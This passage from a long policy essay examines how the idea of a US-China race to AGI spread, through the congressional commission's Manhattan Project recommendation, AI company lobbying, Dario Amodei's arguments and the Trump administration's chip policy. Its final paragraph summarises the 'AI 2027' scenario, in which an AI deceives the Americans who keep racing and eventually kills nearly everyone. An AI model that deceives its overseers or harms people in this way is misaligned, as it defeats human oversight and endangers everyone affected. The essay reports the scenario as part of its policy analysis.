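*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress, called for an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024. The bipartisan commission advises Congress and cannot make policy. The AGI programme was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

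The commission wanted Congress to pay for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. The recommendation includes nothing about keeping an AGI under control or protecting it from spies.

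The chapter then gives a fairly conventional account of economic and military rivalry. It covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI, and argues that whichever country leads in such technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". The commission cites a paper from the bank Goldman Sachs for the claim that AI could reshape that balance, and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that puts AI's economic value at up to $4.4 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, was imagining whole economies that grew by tens of per cent a year. The commission also cites Sullivan's speech of September 2022, in which he abandoned the "couple of generations" rule, on how certain technologies speed up progress in others.

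The commission's evidence on Chinese AI is mixed and often reassuring. It found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It reported an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and quoted Alibaba's chairman, who thought Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind American ones. But it also noted that some analysts considered two Chinese models about as good as GPT-4 by June 2024, and that China was spending heavily to catch up. None of this evidence concerns a Chinese attempt to build AGI.

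Dickens, the forum reader who went through the witnesses, had found only CSET among groups close to the AI risk movement. The chapter supports his finding. It draws on a hearing in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, at which Ngor Luong of CSET testified about Chinese technology funding. The commission quotes a finding by her and two colleagues that most of the state's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". One could also count Edward Parker of RAND, since Matheny ran RAND by then, but the commission quotes him on export controls for quantum computers. In a footnote, it cites "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", an article by Helen Toner and two co-authors, to play down a Chinese model that the press had praised for its size.

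The commission had therefore received the reassuring message about China that some AI risk thinkers were trying to send, and it published that message but still recommended a race.

Jacob Helberg, the commissioner most closely associated with the recommendation, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" and that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The first remark is much milder than Aschenbrenner's promise of complete dominance, but the second is stronger than anything Aschenbrenner had said about China, because Aschenbrenner wrote about a Chinese effort that had yet to begin. Helberg defended the proposal in public, but this does not establish that he wrote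 it or that the other commissioners accepted it because of him.

### The missing evidence about China

On the day the report came out, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, looked for support for Helberg's claim. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them in the recommendations. But Reuters had printed the claim unchallenged in a short article that far more people would read. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

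Lovely then considered China's stated aims. Its 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, which he thought was only slightly more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts. By comparison, some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year. He also cited Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI, who had described a party document from July 2024 as the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached China's top leaders. Lovely compared the commission's alarm to the missile gap, but he did not claim to have shown that China was not racing.

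He also listed mistakes that suggested nobody with technical knowledge had checked the text. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. Its definition of AGI required a system to be at least as good as humans and also better than the cleverest of them at every task, so it was unclear what Congress was supposed to buy. (Lovely made a slip too. He gave the whole report 344 endnotes, but this chapter alone has more than 600.)

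One reader who shared Lovely's fear of a race thought this was a poor way to argue. People can be wrong about the name of a chatbot and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. A public plan from 2017 is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after the field had changed. Lovely replied that the commission had wanted to prove the point and could not, which was fairly convincing evidence against it.

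Lovely's answer is reasonable. The commission receives classified briefings, so Helberg might have known something he could not publish. But the commission named its sources for this chapter as the February hearing, conversations with experts and open research. If it had secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, it could have said so without revealing the details. The reader was right about the 2017 plan, however. Lovely showed that the commission had no published grounds for saying China was racing, and Chinese intentions remained an open question.

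### How much the essay influenced the commission

Aschenbrenner's essay could have influenced the commission, since he published it in June 2024 and the commission was still adding material to its chapter in September. The recommendation also mentions AGI without any groundwork in the pages that follow. This suggests that somebody brought the idea in from outside the commission's research, and by then Aschenbrenner had written the best-known argument for it.

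Aschenbrenner did not invent the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, though. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme could work, people in Silicon Valley's AI circles had discussed it "for years" before he took it to a wider public. A commissioner who advised the head of a technology company could easily have heard it from them. Mathers searched the commission's report for Aschenbrenner's name and found nothing, which is consistent with the idea having come from either his essay or those circles.

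The proposals also differ. Aschenbrenner wanted strict security for the companies' research and a lead long enough to use some of it for safety, and he expected the state to take charge. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. The commission asked for money and priority for private companies and left out both security and safety, so a company that sells AI to the government would have had little to object to. If the commission was following the essay, it kept the race but dropped Aschenbrenner's reasons for needing a comfortable lead.

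Proof that the essay influenced the commission would be a draft from before June 2024 with no mention of AGI, or a commissioner's account of where the idea came from. The forum users who blamed Aschenbrenner, or themselves, had neither. Somebody involved had probably at least heard of the essay, since it was widely discussed that summer. It is unknown whether the commission would have made a different recommendation without it.

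### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme. In the spring of 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* still treated a national project as something for the future. It listed the recommendation among "growing calls" for more government involvement and warned that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy.

The commission itself moved on to other subjects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists six hearings from that year, which dealt with Chinese industrial policy, South-East Asia, space, energy, supply chains, and China's ties to Russia, Iran and North Korea. None has AI in its title. AI may well have come up at some of them, but a commission that really believed AGI would settle the contest with China would probably have held at least one hearing about it.

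The commission tried to securitise AGI, but Congress did not adopt its recommendation. This case therefore lacks the fourth link in the charge, a changed decision. The recommendation may still have made talk of an AGI race more respectable in Washington, but that effect is smaller and much harder to measure.

### A forecast or a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Gideon Futerman warned about the essay in July 2024, before he and Katzke wrote *The Manhattan Trap*. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous world he claimed to describe. He drew on Sears's contrast between protecting a nation and protecting humanity.

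Futerman counted words in the essay to show which kind of threat Aschenbrenner had in mind. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the United States and saw China as the threat, whereas most people who warn about superintelligence see the AI itself as the threat.

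The counts are a little unfair, because Aschenbrenner often discusses the danger to everyone using other terms, and in his chapter on China alone he mentions "self-destruction" five times. Futerman's criticism of the remedy is stronger. Aschenbrenner wants one country to win in response to a danger that all countries share, and he gives a treaty only one dismissive paragraph and a footnote.

Futerman's best argument is that slowing down would be hard once the United States had gained its lead. Advocates must first convince the government that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead, or it won't pay for a crash programme. They must then convince the same government that it can safely give up some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner does not explain why officials would find slowing down easier than they did with the Manhattan Project or the missile gap.

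Another of Futerman's arguments has held up less well. He thought AGI might be so expensive that no one would build it without a huge government effort, in which case Aschenbrenner was hastening AGI by calling for one. But Aschenbrenner had predicted companies would spend trillions of dollars before the government stepped in, and AI has kept advancing quickly with private money and without a national AGI project.

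In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner forecast how governments would respond to AI, but he also urged the United States to act. He expected officials in Washington and Beijing to wake up when they saw AI writing software and earning vast revenues, with or without his essay. His defenders can therefore say that he only forecast what governments would do anyway. That is plausible, and Biggs's test supports it on the technology, since AI would have improved whether or not anyone believed him. But he also wrote that "the United States must win", that it was time to treat AGI as a challenge to national security, and that Americans should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. A government that followed the last of these instructions would behave as if China were racing before China had decided to.

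Futerman accepted that the essay's effect would depend on who took it up. He quoted an anonymous scholar who said of Aschenbrenner, "He had a choice between making a large impact and making a positive one." So far, there is little evidence that the essay has had a large impact on American policy. The prophecy could fulfil itself only if Chinese leaders heard it and responded. The reader who argued with Lovely thought that China was probably not yet racing towards AGI, but might start because of what Americans were now saying. The state newspaper China Daily (2024) reported the recommendation within nine days, along with experts' opinion that the commission had made Washington look weak and on the defensive.

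## AI companies as a rival explanation

Technology companies had more money and lobbyists than AI risk thinkers, and a more obvious reason to talk about a race. In "When the Chips are Down", a paper dated April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue that companies and their investors persuaded Washington to accept the idea of a race. Liu based much of her article for Transformer on the paper.

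The article traces the claim that America is racing China and must win, from China's national AI plan of 2017 to the American AI Action Plan of 2025. It draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, company submissions, press reports and interviews with China specialists, and looks at what each speaker wanted from the government. This method is good for finding out who used the claim and for what purpose, but weaker for finding out whether officials would have acted differently without it.

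The authors have ties to the people accused in the rival charge. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds both Transformer, which Hashim edits, and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an AI risk researcher. They might all prefer companies to take the blame. But the article discloses the funding, mentions that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and says that institutions the foundation funded seem to have helped shape Biden's policy. The ties are a reason for caution about how the authors divide the blame, more than about their quotations, which anyone can check.

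### What companies used the race for

Facebook was early to use China as an argument against regulation. In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes from the notes he brought to the hearing. If a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

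Defence contractors used competition with China to sell their products. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale one worth $249 million, while the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the Pentagon was a willing customer. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had himself cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

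According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman had linked AGI, China and the Manhattan Project seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay and the congressional commission did. OpenAI eventually raised billions elsewhere, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

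By 2024 investors were using the race as an argument against AI safety rules. A California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, the sort of rule many AI risk thinkers had wanted. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill did not become law, but it had other opponents with other objections, so it is hard to say how much the argument about China mattered.

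The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan. In March OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. In 2023 Altman had told the Senate that regulation was "essential". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

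Abiri compares OpenAI's submission with those of Google and Anthropic. All three companies presented their requests as matters of national security. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a "patchwork" of state rules, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked for more electricity and warned that American developers might otherwise have to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

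The five links in the charge against AI risk thinkers apply to companies too. Companies clearly sent the message, and officials received it in hearings, meetings and formal submissions. The evidence that officials believed it is mixed, as Altman's failed pitch shows. There is even less evidence that it changed their decisions, because Congress and the Pentagon had their own reasons to worry about China. The idea of an "AI cold war" also came mainly from state actors and policy pundits, according to He and Heeks.

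### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about fifteen hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and sorted passages from the transcripts into themes. She found that senators shared three beliefs voiced by industry witnesses: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were advancing the country's values and interests by building it. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

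Her examples of AI nationalism are mild. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted to balance the dangers of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". The head of a company that detects fake videos advised against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies. None of them said the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest.

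Leach thinks the senators took these ideas from industry, but her examples do not establish this. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally appeared at the third and the head of the video company at the fifth. Coons may have heard the same thing from other companies or read about China's plans in the newspaper. Leach also overstates how far industry dominated the hearings. She says industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses. It places eight of them entirely in the technology industry and another five partly or formerly in it.

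AI risk thinkers were among the witnesses, though Leach makes little of this. The witnesses at the second hearing, Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were all known for warning about catastrophe. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But Russell also told the senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Although he was explaining why people would be tempted to build AGI, a senator could easily have remembered only how much it would be worth.

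The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, believed that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and he knew that experts had asked for a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, citing a "gold rush" in which everybody was trying to reach the gold. At least in the passage that Leach quotes, he accepted the AI risk thinkers' view of how powerful AI could become but rejected the pause because of commercial competition.

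### Companies that wanted different things

Company influence best explains deregulation and military contracts, because most of the companies involved stood to gain from them. It explains chip controls less well, since these cost American chipmakers one of their largest markets. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a political consensus that put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals. If companies had simply got the policy they wanted, Nvidia would presumably have kept its Chinese customers. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tightening them, although Anthropic supported the controls.

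Company leaders also talk about China in very different ways. *The Guardian* compared them in September 2026, and the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) summarised its report in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), whose headline says US AI giants are becoming more hawkish. Amodei was the loudest about the danger from China. Altman and Zuckerberg treated the race more as a business and economic matter, Nvidia's Jensen Huang supported the use of Chinese models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely mentioned China in public. The report also said that AI companies had hired senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations to work on policy and geopolitical risk, so the companies' views may partly reflect what those officials already thought.

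*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year before. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Election spending is larger. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two funds of its own.

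These sums show how much companies now care about AI policy, but the spending came too late to explain how the race began, because the administration had already restricted chip sales in October 2022. The companies also don't all lobby for the same policies. POGO pointed out that some favour more oversight, although an activist told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has spent millions lobbying for safety rules, according to *The Guardian*, while promising to fight any measure that it thinks would let China overtake the United States.

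### Dario Amodei's two roles

The Internet Governance Project describes two camps, one that warned about uncontrollable superintelligence and another that said America was in a race. Amodei belongs to both. In Senate testimony in July 2023, he warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to American national security within two to three years. He also argued that a pause would only hand power to adversaries who did not share American values.

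"Machines of Loving Grace" set out his fuller plan, an "entente strategy" in which democracies would gain a lead in AI and then use it to bargain with their rivals. They would use the threat of a superior, AI-equipped military and offer access to AI's economic benefits as an incentive. As Transformer describes the bargain, authoritarian countries could have those benefits if they became liberal democracies.

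These terms are harsher than Aschenbrenner's, which included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. The plan also requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage, since few governments would dismantle themselves unless a rival had one. Chinese leaders who took the plan seriously would have a strong reason not to fall behind. In the invented example with two states, they would face the loss of 100.

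Amodei's argument for export controls depends on powerful AI arriving soon. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that China is "several years behind" in producing the most advanced chips in quantity. He thinks the critical period for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI, probably falls within those same years. He argues that selling China chips would therefore give its AI industry a "giant boost" during that period. If powerful AI were decades away, China would have time to build its own chip industry first, and the controls would achieve much less. Buchanan, by contrast, defended the same policy as sensible whatever one expected from AI.

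Amodei keeps some distance from other AI risk thinkers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the essay that contains this argument, he criticised "doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. He called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His critics think Merton's concept of the self-fulfilling prophecy applies better to what Amodei says about China.

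By September 2026 Amodei had come to think that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace," meaning the pace at which companies make their models more capable. He still opposed stopping, partly because that would leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he thought the United States could slow down only by an amount that would not let China catch up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the legislation he proposed in a sequel that autumn, including compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. On the usual account, this process would turn a small lead into a decisive one.

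These positions are more compatible than they may seem. Someone who wants the United States to slow down safely has a reason to hold China back first, much as Aschenbrenner wanted his country to have a lead it could partly use for safety. But this requires China to tolerate being held back and, ideally, to slow down too. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledged that the study was not about political leaders.

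Early reactions in China partly support the letter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reported experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a DeepSeek researcher wrote that he felt he had to keep working because everyone else would, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, but he had used much the same argument against a pause in 2023.

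Others suspect Amodei of acting in his company's interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everybody slow down. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, nevertheless responded favourably. A leading company may well benefit if its competitors have to slow down too. But critics have also attributed companies' talk of China to a wish to speed up without regulation. Because self-interest can account for either policy, it does little to explain why Amodei moved from one towards the other. His fear of losing control is at least as good an explanation, since he had expressed it for years.

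Amodei's career supports part of each explanation. His argument for a decisive lead came partly from RAND, which had AI risk funding, and it rests on a forecast of AI's power that many AI risk thinkers share. His influence in Washington depends heavily on Anthropic. A researcher with identical opinions would not have had millions of dollars for lobbying or former White House officials on staff.

### Borrowed arguments or just the word "China"

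Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal could succeed if its backers attached the word "China" to it. Most of the companies' arguments support her claim. Zuckerberg was defending a social network. Wang told Congress that the country that most quickly builds new technology into its armed forces "wins", which is a claim about using AI, not about inventing AGI first. The argument on the website against SB 1047 depended only on the fear of falling behind. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive warned that a rush of state laws would help China. Companies could have made similar arguments even if Bostrom had never written about superintelligence.

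Rendall and colleagues record that Zuckerberg was still calling in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The exceptions come mainly from companies with roots in the AI risk movement. Altman needed the idea of AGI to explain why a small laboratory should receive billions of dollars, and Amodei needed it to explain why chip controls were urgent. Landau-Taylor would say that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would exist without the movement. If he is right, AI risk thinkers influenced the two companies' talk of a race by helping to create them, whether or not anyone in government read about decisive strategic advantage.

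Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, turned the movement's language against it. In an essay against safety regulation, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He kept the idea of an overwhelming danger from AI but attributed the danger to China instead of the machine. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes a similar change among policymakers. In 2021 and 2022, he writes, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". He does not name the people who made this change, so his account doesn't show whether they came from companies, the government or the AI risk movement.

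Companies therefore seem to have relied very little on AI risk thinkers when they wanted contracts or fewer rules, and more when they wanted to justify building AGI itself or keeping it from China.

### Self-interest and truth

Companies that profit from a claim may still be right. Transformer concedes that some of the people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it and have legitimate concerns. Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly objects that the claim is wrong. He calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling, so he agrees with critics of the AI risk movement about how a race could start but disagrees with them about who is to blame. Studies of American lobbying can't establish whether the race is a fiction, because that depends on what China has been doing.

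Abiri examines the companies' argument rather than their motives. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice," the claim that a country should give up safety rules because extra speed does more for its security than the rules would. He rejects all three assumptions the argument depends on: that speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down, and that racing ahead makes the country safer.

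On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It seems foolish to abandon rules for a lead that disappears so quickly, but a company could use the same figures to argue that the race is close and the country must hurry. The figures also do not refute Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months could be enough once AI was improving itself. Past models did not improve themselves, so their record is a poor test of his forecast.

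Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, because companies dislike uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness. Regulation may affect AI companies more, especially if a rule delays a release by months while a competitor goes ahead.

His answer to the third is more convincing. He borrows the division of threats into short, medium and long term from Amodei's Senate testimony, and argues that weaker rules make all three worse. Cyberattacks and disinformation become easier, more people can get help with biological weapons, and competing countries may build an AGI they cannot control. An American company's model can do this kind of damage to the United States whether or not China is behind.

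Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar criticism of Amodei. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Bauschard asks why the United States would still be able to control AI if it became so powerful that none of these mattered. Katzke and Futerman had raised the same problem for a national superintelligence project, and it is just as serious when the person proposing the lead is sincere.

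Motive affects how much weight officials should give to a claim they cannot check. When Altman told intelligence officers about a Chinese AGI project, he was also asking them for money, so his word alone was weak evidence that the project existed. The evidence is not much stronger if several companies repeat the claim but each wants something from the government and none has independent information about China.

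## The Trump administration's race without AGI

Donald Trump's second administration has talked about an AI race more than any American government before it. But in 2025 its leading AI officials rejected the forecast of a decisive AI advantage, which AI risk thinkers are accused of spreading. Winning the race still became the stated aim of American AI policy. If race framing depended on belief in a decisive advantage, it should have faded when these officials replaced Biden's.

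### DeepSeek and the repeal of Biden's order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, four months earlier. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the release of o1 showed competitors what they most needed to know, which was that the approach worked.

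Investors reacted about a week after R1's release, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies", according to Transformer.

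But R1 cannot have been the reason for the repeal. The Republican Party had already promised it in its July 2024 platform, complaining that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. DeepSeek gave Sacks a better argument for a decision his party had already made. Biden's order probably hadn't hamstrung anybody much either, since it mainly required companies to share their safety test results.

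People in Washington drew opposite lessons about chips from R1. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had got round the export controls by buying Nvidia chips through Singapore. Phenomenal World argues that supporters of the controls face a dilemma, because either the controls worked and DeepSeek did not need the chips, or DeepSeek had the chips and the controls failed. But DeepSeek may have bought its chips legally. It reported using H800 chips for the model on which it built R1, and Nvidia could legally sell those to China until October 2023. Controls can also slow a country down without stopping it.

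R1's effect on belief in a decisive advantage matters more to the charge against AI risk thinkers. Anyone who thought, as Aschenbrenner did, that a lead of a few months might be decisive had good reason to be alarmed that China was only a few months behind. But R1 also suggested that no lead would last, and if so, there was little reason to stake everything on being first. Trump's officials mostly took this second view, but they still talked as if a short lead could be decisive.

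Vice President JD Vance set the tone in February 2025 at an international summit in Paris. Earlier summits in the series had concentrated on safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and he warned other governments against regulating American companies too tightly. He also said AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them, which suggests he did not expect it to soon outdo people at nearly everything.

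### Dominance as market share

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan's first sentence says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The second defines the winner: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. The government's web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has "security" in place of "military". An ecosystem here means chips, data centres, models and applications, together with the people who use them. A country can have the largest ecosystem without being the first to build AGI.

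This is the diffusion race, in which the winner is the country whose AI products and chips are most widely used. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer" forecasts of one leading model improving itself and leaving the rest behind had failed, and that the best models were all performing about equally well.

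Sacks was rejecting the argument for a decisive strategic advantage. His evidence was thin, because nobody had yet built a model that could do most of the work of improving itself. Krishnan's "proven wrong" looked even more premature a year later, after AI had kept advancing quickly. But whether warnings pushed these officials into a race depends only on what they believed, not on whether they were right. The officials closest to AI policy had heard the claim that the first to build AGI would dominate, and they publicly dismissed it while writing a plan for American dominance.

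Politicians outside the White House also argued for racing China without appealing to AGI. Announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". In December 2025 Trump used the race as an argument against state AI laws. His order on those laws, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains".

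Law professors Arbel and Tokson think the idea of a race is a mistake. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which ended when somebody reached the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish line. They also argue that knowledge leaks so fast that the leader's progress helps its rivals advance. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges, then training their models on them. The two professors acknowledge that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy.

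Much of this is an argument against racing to AGI, which Sacks was not proposing. But they also question whether a country can win a diffusion race. People switch easily between AI models according to price and convenience, so today's market leader may not keep its customers. Phenomenal World cites Marietje Schaake, who warns instead that AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure and defence that replacing it is very expensive. Both could be right about different products. A company can change its chatbot quickly, whereas a government that has filled its data centres with American chips will probably keep them for years. If so, the administration had reason to care more about exporting chips than models.

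### Selling chips to a rival

A diffusion race reverses the usual argument for export controls. Developers write their software for a particular company's chips, and moving it to another's is slow and costly. If Chinese developers go on using Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers, revenue and the experience it needs to improve its own chips. A ban gives Huawei the Chinese market to itself. Sacks therefore preferred letting Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China every incentive to make its own. In a diffusion race, who makes the chips matters more than who owns them, whereas ownership matters most to someone who expects a decisive advantage, because chips bring their owner closer to AGI.

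Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. It is not among the fastest chips for training models, but it is very good at running them. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. In August the government agreed to let the sales proceed in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The Commerce Department changed its rules the next month so that it could approve such sales case by case.

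In a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, a group of security hawks that included officials from Trump's first term called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. Their objection did not depend on AGI either. They wanted to keep useful hardware away from a military rival, which was also the aim of the supercomputer restrictions of 2015 and 2019. Someone who expected AGI soon would have had an additional, much stronger reason to object.

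The chip sales to China are the best evidence of what the administration believed. A government that expected the first builder of superintelligence to rule the world would not sell its main rival the means to build it, and certainly not in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Other explanations are that Nvidia wanted the business and that, as some hawks suspected, Trump was offering a concession before trade talks, when American manufacturers depended on Chinese rare earths. But neither would have justified the sales to someone who feared a decisive Chinese advantage.

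The policy could work only if China was willing to depend on American technology, and it soon met resistance. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, this so angered officials in China, where the opium trade is still remembered, that they told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

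The Action Plan promised to stop adversaries from using American innovations for their own ends, so the administration's chip sales were hard to reconcile with its own strategy. Transformer calls the administration's approach far less coherent than Biden's. This incoherence shows that people who disagreed about whether to sell chips to China could all say they were trying to win the race.

### Officials who may have taken AGI more seriously

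Not everyone in the administration dismissed AGI. The most direct link with AI risk thinkers is "AI 2027", a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with several others, including Scott Alexander. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research, and China steals an American model and races to catch up. If the Americans keep racing, their AI deceives them and eventually kills nearly everyone. In another ending, they slow down in time to make it safe.

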